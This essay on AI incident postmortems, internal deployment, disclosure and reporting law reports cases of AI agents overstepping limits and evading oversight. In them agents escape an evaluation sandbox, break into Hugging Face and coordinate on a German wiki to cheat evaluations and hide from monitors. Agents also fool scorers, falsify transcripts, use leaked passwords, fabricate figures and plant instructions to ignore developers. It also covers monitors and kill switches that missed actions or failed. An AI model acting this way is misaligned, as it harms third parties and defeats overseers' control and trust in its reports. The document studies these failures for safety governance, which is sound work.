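| GPT-4o, 2025 | People's approval of an answer shows that it helped them | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Expert testers, before the launch | Tests for flattery, and power to block a launch over behaviour |
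| Claude's servers, 2025 | A serious fault would show up in test scores | Benchmarks, safety, performance and canary groups | Users, after release | More sensitive tests, run continuously on live systems |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Staff were testing what customers used | Staff use, code reviews and a narrow set of tests | Users, after release | More staff on the public version, broader tests and gradual rollouts |

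## Failures found inside AI companies before release

The faults in GPT-4o and Claude reached customers before the companies understood them. A company can sometimes find such faults earlier through internal deployment, in which its own staff and systems use a model before or without a public release. Internal deployment can serve as a pilot but can still harm outsiders. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared such a failure to a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were never on board.

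### A model that kept trying

Limited internal use of an OpenAI research model revealed failures that evaluations had missed. The model could work on one problem for a very long time, and in spring 2026 it disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture.

Earlier models had usually stopped and reported back when they met a restriction, but this one looked for a way round it. In one exercise, OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, while the instructions for the public contest it was working on called for publishing them on an outside website. The model spent an hour getting past the restrictions and published the results there. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the new method, and six later record-breaking entries cited it.

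In another case, OpenAI's controls judged one action at a time. Each of the model's actions looked acceptable on its own, but together they were an attempt to obtain other people's private answers.

OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures and trained the model to remember its instructions better in long sessions. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it and alert the user. Engineers then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access, and on 20 July reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

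OpenAI's evidence that this pilot worked is thin, because the company doesn't say how many sessions it monitored, how often the model misbehaved before and after the changes, how many false alarms the monitor raised or how large the replay was. If the replay had included 20 serious incidents and the safeguards had caught them all, the safeguards could still miss up to about 15% of such incidents, by the rule of three. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model doesn't always repeat its behaviour in a replay, so the safeguards may not be the reason a replayed session passes without incident.

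The severity ratings deserve some doubt too. One of the "low-severity" actions was a command that would have shut down every program the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out before it ran. OpenAI seems to have rated the actual outcome without counting the harm the command nearly caused. A near miss like this belongs under Google's heading for where the team got lucky.

One weakness of the monitor is that when it pauses a session, the user waiting for the result decides whether to continue. OpenAI has also been adjusting the monitor to interrupt people less often. OpenAI says this hasn't weakened the safeguards, but each adjustment requires another replay because a monitor that interrupts less often may also miss more.

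### Early signs before the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an offline evaluation of their hacking skills. The evaluation should have been harmless, but the agents went beyond the environment meant to contain them, and OpenAI had several chances to notice. The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer technical report.

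| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The people who led the response in July did not grasp the significance of the message board |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an evaluation whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
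| 4 and 5 July | The agents' activity made an internal service crash, and responders found that someone had taken control of it | Opened a security incident, removed the agents' access and rebuilt the service |
| 7 July | | Resumed the evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Did not detect it |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Did not detect it |
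| 16 and 17 July | Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken in | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 and 20 July | An alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Stopped the evaluation, traced the activity to its agents and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | Announced its involvement |

More than six weeks passed between the first observation and the break-in. The alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, appears in the technical report but not in the shorter account. By then, two groups at OpenAI had seen agents communicating without permission, yet the leaders of the July response didn't know what the message board meant. Detection had worked at least in part, but communication failed between the people who saw something odd and the people who could act on it.

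The July responders treated the incident as a security flaw and fixed the service that the agents had misused. They did find real flaws, but the agents still had the same habits and tasks, so they looked for another way out and found one within about a day of the restart. The refund team would make the same mistake if it repaired its connection to one payment provider without asking why its agent sends requests twice.

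Some of the tasks may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. The evaluation's design relied on agents giving up on hopeless tasks. Earlier models had roughly done so, but the long-running model's behaviour had already shown that this was no longer a safe assumption. OpenAI was also monitoring the written reasoning of models in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations.

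OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals should have led to a faster response. As with the testers' unease about GPT-4o, nobody outside the company knows how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. A good postmortem would therefore explain why letting the run continue looked reasonable on 27 June. OpenAI's report records the decision but not the reasons for it, and the company says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signals.

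Stopping the work also took time. OpenAI began shutting down the evaluation soon after the alert on 19 July. It reported on 23 July that all work with the models most responsible had ended, but then found another version still in use on 29 July.

### Deciding when to stop and when to restart

OpenAI's most specific remedy is a time limit for investigating severe alerts. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning. Staff must respond to the most severe alerts at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

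Under the new rule, staff would need a reason to let a run continue once someone had classed an alert as severe, whereas on 27 June they wanted a reason to stop it. The change makes sense because ignoring a real escape costs far more than pausing for a false alarm. If pausing an evaluation for a day costs $100,000 and ignoring a real escape costs $50 million, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alert is genuine exceeds one in 500, so people who wait until they feel fairly sure will wait far too long.

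Staff have 30 minutes to respond once they receive the alert. OpenAI aims to alert them within 30 minutes of the monitor detecting a problem, so an hour could pass before anyone pauses anything. It is working on automatic shutdown for cases where nobody responds, and eventually for all severe cases.

OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it also says it used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. If the current monitor includes those improvements, OpenAI has partly tested it on the case it learned from, and the next failure may look different.

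A later incident suggests that stopping a model may be the harder part. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in autumn 2026. In Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* ("Veteran of 12 OpenAI launches resigns in protest"), he describes an alarm that should have shut down a model during training but didn't. Someone ended the run by hand two and a half hours after the alarm. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* calls this a failed "kill switch". It is unclear when staff learned of the alarm, and therefore whether the delay broke the 30-minute rule. Either way, teams need to practise stopping their systems. The refund team could switch off refunds at a test shop once a month and time how long it takes.

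OpenAI also promised to make clear who may stop a run, isolate systems, notify other companies and approve a restart, but it did not name them in its report. The authority to restart deserves at least as much attention as the authority to stop, because the July responders did stop the agents, and the break-in followed a restart two days later. It would be sensible to require that, before a restart, someone who isn't waiting for the results agrees that the team has explained everything it saw, including the behaviour that didn't cause the outage.

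OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that in August the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and its new safeguards. The smaller runs could give early warning of problems, but not of behaviour that appears only in a larger run. OpenAI described the evidence it wanted before restarting only in general terms, so outsiders can't judge whether it met its own standard. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, reported that the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

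In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do in internal tests. OpenAI thereby kept a promise it had made after the GPT-4o update to let bad behaviour block a launch. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the decision but said that such choices shouldn't depend on a company's voluntary process alone. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not fix the cause. The same warning applies to the tests OpenAI built from the long-running model's failures.

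### Two reports on the same incident

Leaders of other AI companies were asking for a fuller explanation within days of OpenAI's announcement in July, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. The same day, METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, released a separate study by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

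METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the better source on what the agents did. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task but wanted to help the group.

The two reports differ on why the agents did it. OpenAI emphasises attempts to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and OpenAI also describes some of this. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would help against agents searching for them but do little to stop agents from making a false result look genuine.

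The OpenAI and METR accounts are also hard to reconcile on whether the records are reliable. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed, though the falsifications all appeared to be experiments and easy to spot. Both statements could be true if the monitors use different records from the ones METR received. OpenAI should explain the discrepancy, because any postmortem on an agent depends on its records.

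METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, where they read about 1,300 transcripts and questioned nine researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, because there was far too much material to read by hand, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but METR says nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. METR also admits it was conscious of not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

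OpenAI set the period under investigation, which began on 26 June, a month after its team first saw the behaviour. The agreed scope excluded how OpenAI had responded, whether its remedies would work and how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI is therefore the only source on why the early signs didn't lead anyone to stop, which is the question that matters most for other organisations. A reader commenting on METR's report on the forum LessWrong called the terms extremely restrictive and asked for the access and editorial independence that the NTSB has when it investigates air accidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR also wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents, and ideally to retrain models without parts of that data to see what caused the behaviour.

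### The dispute over iterative deployment

Iterative deployment means releasing AI systems in steps and using what is learned at each step to improve safeguards. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so a company also has to learn from limited, monitored use. The case of the long-running model supports this, because its persistence was new and nobody had built a test for what it would do when it met an obstacle.

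The argument doesn't account for companies failing to use what they learn in time, as happened in the other cases. Microsoft's trial in India probably revealed the Bing chatbot's hostility before the launch, and OpenAI's staff saw the agents' behaviour weeks before the break-in. The Hugging Face incident also began in an evaluation of a model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so it is weak evidence on whether the public should get models in steps. It does show that testing has become risky enough to need its own limits and stop rules.

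The dispute is also about how much caution the policy allows. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, but withheld the full version for fear of misuse and let a few news outlets try a demonstration. It later released a partial version, and the full model months after that. In 2025, OpenAI said it had been this cautious because it believed at the time that human-level AI would arrive in a sudden leap. In the passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, OpenAI called that caution "disproportionate" to the apparent power of the systems of the time.

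Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, was closely involved in the discussions about GPT-2. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports his objections to the company's account. He says that OpenAI released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, exactly as iterative deployment requires, and that expectations of a sudden leap played no part. The order of the releases fits his description, but the reasons behind them are harder to check because he and the company give different accounts. Waiting delayed the release by some months, and GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless. Calling the caution excessive for that reason would be outcome bias, because OpenAI had to decide before it knew how the model would turn out.

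Brundage's larger worry was that OpenAI would dismiss concerns as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. The decision on 27 June looks like a small example, because the run continued even after responders had traced the unauthorised activity to it. The 30-minute rule moves OpenAI towards Brundage's position, at least for severe alerts.

Robert Trager of Oxford University told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases often and changes little each time. After a large change, experience with the old model is a poor guide to the new one. This happened with the long-running model, when restrictions that had been enough for its predecessors failed to contain it.

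By October 2026, Brundage regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. In an exchange quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, he said that companies should learn from experience what they can't learn any other way, but that the term had become an excuse for releasing products with known flaws when nobody learns anything from it. An OpenAI employee known as roon replied that the policy had been a massive success, and that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, the industry will have learned this through iterative deployment.

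Roon's defence is too easy, because if every failure counts as a lesson, no failure could count against the policy. Brundage's distinction is more useful in practice. Anthropic released Claude for Chrome knowing that some staged attacks still worked, but it limited the release to 1,000 people. A company in that position can ask what those users will reveal that paid testers could not, because without an answer it is only launching a flawed product slowly.

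In his resignation essay in *The Atlantic*, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson writes that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" and that the scale of these failures is growing as systems become more capable. He wants AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, and says that in three and a half years, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague with experience in aircraft or reactor safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of Robinson's criticism correct.

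The first half of Robinson's claim is true almost by definition, because a method that finds faults by letting them happen needs some to happen. Yeager's test flights found faults in the same way, but in steps small enough that he could still glide home. The long-running model's failure was similarly limited, since the only lasting damage was that some results became public. In the Hugging Face incident, nothing confined the damage to OpenAI's own systems.

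It is less certain whether failures are growing. The flattering version of GPT-4o affected far more people in 2025 than the Hugging Face incident did in 2026, although an unauthorised attack on another company is a more alarming kind of failure. A handful of cases that companies chose or were forced to disclose can't establish a trend, but Robinson's argument doesn't depend on a trend. Trial and error requires that people survive the error and can correct it, and he quotes Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September, as seeing a real risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near future. If Christiano is right, a company would have to rule out that kind of failure before trying the system at all, even in a pilot.

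## What organisations report doing and what the law requires

Public incidents show how AI companies behave when something has gone badly wrong, but researchers mostly have to ask teams how they ordinarily release and review their systems.

### What teams and companies say they do

In 2022, Shreya Shankar and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who ran machine-learning systems for uses such as chatbots, self-driving cars and finance. The engineers described evaluating models throughout a staged release, then monitoring them and responding to failures. The interviews predate ChatGPT, so they mainly show that people who ran older kinds of AI already knew about staged release. They can't show how common it was. Even if the 18 had been a random sample and half had described a given practice, the share of all such engineers who followed it could have been anywhere from 26% to 74%.

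Written assumptions may be less common, since the practitioners Mothilal interviewed recorded theirs only loosely. Alenezi reviewed the research on building AI systems and found that the least studied phase of a project is requirements work, when a team would normally write down its assumptions. He also concluded that nobody has adequately measured how much the newer practices help. Reliable figures are hard to find for how many AI teams keep an assumptions log or write blameless postmortems.

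Developers also answer voluntary questionnaires. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* includes a question on whether the developer uses incident reports, including those that other organisations share, to help identify risks. One developer answered "yes" without saying which reports it read or what it changed as a result.

Companies' published policies are more specific. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to writing down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. This is close to an assumptions log. The evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in relied on agents giving up on hopeless tasks. If anyone at OpenAI recorded that assumption, doing so did not prevent the break-in.

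The same policy requires investigators to determine an incident's root cause, but makes a retrospective optional, as OpenAI "may also conduct a retrospective if needed". Google's teams agree on their triggers beforehand, whereas this wording leaves OpenAI to decide after the failure.

### When a company has to report a failure

A company can usually keep a postmortem private, but several new laws require developers of the most capable models to report certain failures to the authorities. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

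| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A serious incident, such as a serious cybersecurity breach, or serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 5 days for the breach and 15 for the harm, from when the company becomes aware | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | The reports are not public |
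| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident, such as harm from a catastrophic risk, or a loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The reports are exempt from public records requests |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety incident, with much the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual reports by that office |
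| Illinois's SB 315 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general | A redacted copy of each yearly audit |

The EU deadlines come from the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed in full, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) also mentions a two-day limit for the most severe incidents. The New York details come from the announcement Governor Kathy Hochul's office made when she signed the law in December 2025.

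Laws in California, New York and Illinois define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the three definitions virtually identical. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use. Moving to another state or country would therefore not help a company avoid them.

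Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A company therefore can't delay its report until the postmortem is finished. OpenAI published its technical report 37 days after tracing the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Within three days, a company can probably say what happened and what it has switched off, but not why the incident happened. Its postmortem should record when somebody first had good reason to believe an incident had occurred, because regulators may later ask whether the report was late.

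Illinois will also be the first state to require independent audits, but only from 2028. Each auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and explain any deviations. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. This should let outsiders compare a company's written policy with its practice, although a company could comply with the law and still have an unsafe model.

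### The wiki incident

DseWiki is a German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. From mid-May 2026, OpenAI's agents used it as a message board to exchange tips on cheating in the company's evaluations, hacking, and hiding their activity from the people monitoring them.

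The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published its findings on 4 September. According to Nolan, the researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, and roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher. Other reports give figures of up to almost 20,000 posts. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others on a backup page.

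The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site. The researchers took this as a sign that staff had found out and shut the agents down. OpenAI told the public nothing at first. On the day the findings came out, Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known for weeks. Unnamed employees said executives had pressured them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The company confirmed the incident the next day.

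According to OpenAI's explanation, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company had followed its usual procedure for security incidents after the Hugging Face attack because the agents had harmed another company's security. OpenAI considered the wiki episode an example of misalignment, in which a model does something its developers did not intend, and had traditionally reported such behaviour in research publications. It also thought the episode resembled cases it had already described.

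The Next Web points out that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts fits neither of the code's two categories neatly, because nobody could show a serious security breach or serious harm. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but wouldn't say when. If OpenAI sent the report before the news broke, it told European officials about the wiki while keeping it from the public.

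American law probably didn't require a report either. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that existing US transparency laws would not cover such events. SB 53 also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, but only if the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Someone at OpenAI would have had to argue that agents sharing tips on a wiki had made a catastrophe materially more likely. That argument is easier to make since the Hugging Face attack, but a company lawyer could easily have rejected it in June.

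OpenAI's claim that it had already disclosed similar cases is less convincing, because when a fault recurs, people need to know that the earlier repairs did not work. Representative Pat Ryan also said that after the Hugging Face attack, he and a colleague had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and that it refused to answer. A company can answer such a question without a reporting standard.

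Senator Blumenthal (2026) sent OpenAI further questions on 9 September, including when it had learned that its agents were using outside websites. His letter quotes an OpenAI employee who told *Time* that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while." Telling the public in June might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's teams had seen similar signs and let the evaluations continue. But it would have allowed other companies to check their own agents and websites for the same behaviour.

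### OpenAI's voluntary reports

On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a procedure for disclosing misalignment cases, along with six reports. It applies to unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight, and unapproved coordination between AI systems. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* notes that a case can qualify even if it caused no harm and isn't part of a wider pattern. The framework can therefore cover near misses, which the laws mostly leave out.

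*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the company's reporting process. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then decide how much investigation it needs. OpenAI aims to publish a report within six business days if the case needs no investigation, and within twelve if it needs a little. Complex cases, which generally involve other organisations, take longer. The company may publish an initial notice before the investigation ends, but legal or security obligations can delay the details.

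Each report is supposed to cover what happened, any harm, how OpenAI discovered the behaviour and what it will do next, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. In one of the first six cases, a user wanted a source for an answer about the sizes of lakes. The model uploaded its own file to a public website to cite as the source, and didn't tell the user. Another model couldn't find a company's earnings, so it searched for leaked passwords to online services, used them without permission and then made up the figures. An unreleased model put instructions to ignore its developers in the summaries it used to continue its work. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.

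These reports could also help companies that don't train models. If the refund team had logged the assumption "The agent tells us when it can't find a payment record", the case of the invented earnings would be a reason to test that assumption again. The team couldn't use the reports to estimate how often this happens, because OpenAI describes them as individual cases that don't indicate frequency. The reports also don't include every case OpenAI knows about.

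The earliest case dated from October 2025, and OpenAI took about eleven months to disclose it. Its new deadlines would allow twelve business days if the case needed only a minor investigation. The company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and less frequent than ideal. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also disclosed similar incidents months after they occurred.

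The wiki incident would qualify for a report under the framework because it involved unapproved coordination. But it also involved someone else's website, so OpenAI could have treated it as a complex case with no fixed deadline. This makes the deadlines loosest for the incidents that outsiders most need to hear about. A simple improvement would be to require an initial notice within six business days for every case that affects another organisation, leaving out only details that would help attackers.

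### Why companies keep quiet

After OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, 15 states demanded that it preserve evidence, and California's attorney general reportedly began an investigation. Reuters reported that OpenAI kept the wiki incident hidden while dealing with this reaction. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* adds that the company acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the software library RubyGems, only after outsiders reported them.

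Timothy Laseter, a professor of practice at the University of Virginia's business school, told Buie-Moltz in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* that the worst outcome would be companies hiding faults because they feared automatic penalties or shutdowns. His colleague Chris Parker compares the problem to product recalls, where a manufacturer often knows about a defect before anyone else can. Parker thinks companies need both a reason to disclose faults and credible consequences if they don't.

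Parker's position seems right, because a law that removed every penalty would give a company little reason to report a fault that nobody else could discover. But the Illinois penalties are small. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law's stricter duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would be less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. Reporting a fault could easily cost more through lawsuits, lost customers and public anger, so a company that considered only its profits might risk the fine.

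Competition also discourages candour. A company that publishes six incidents may look more dangerous than rivals that publish none, although the rivals may have had more incidents or failed to notice theirs. A rule that binds every company would reduce this disadvantage. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for compulsory national requirements on 9 September, between its admission about the wiki and its voluntary framework. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require incident reports and independent audits.

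Outside investigators have a similar conflict, as METR admitted in its report on the Hugging Face attack. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on AI companies for access. An investigator with a legal right to enter, like the NTSB, wouldn't depend on the companies in this way.

### Legal protection for people who report

AI staff have some protection when they raise concerns. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) prohibits retaliation against people who do so in good faith and lets them report anonymously. Under the company's misalignment framework, employees who think an incident should become public can appeal to senior leaders if their colleagues disagree. An appeal would have been little use in the wiki case if, as Reuters reported, the leaders were keeping it quiet. An employee in that position needs to be able to tell someone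 outside the company. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes confidential channels and protection for whistleblowers in the new Illinois law.

Whistleblower laws mainly help people who want to report a danger or somebody else's misconduct, and are much less useful to an engineer who wants to admit a mistake. In aviation, a pilot who descends too early and promptly tells NASA can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The OpenAI staff who advised on 27 June that the evaluation could continue have no comparable legal immunity, so whether they can safely explain their reasoning depends largely on their employer.

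NASA can't punish the pilots who report to it, but AI developers in Illinois must report to the attorney general, who is also the only person who can enforce the law. California's reports go first to the Office of Emergency Services, which makes more sense, and the California Legislature exempted them from the state's public records law. But the office can pass them on to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. Neither arrangement seems likely to persuade a company to report a near miss when the law doesn't require it to.

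Lawmakers could create an AI version of NASA's scheme for failures that caused no serious harm, run by a body with no power to punish. It could give staff and companies limited immunity for honest mistakes that they reported within a few days, but none for recklessness or concealment. NASA protects pilots partly by removing their names, which works because thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a report about hundreds of agents taking over a German wiki would reveal which company was involved even without naming it. The scheme would therefore have to protect companies mainly by limiting how regulators and courts could use what they reported.
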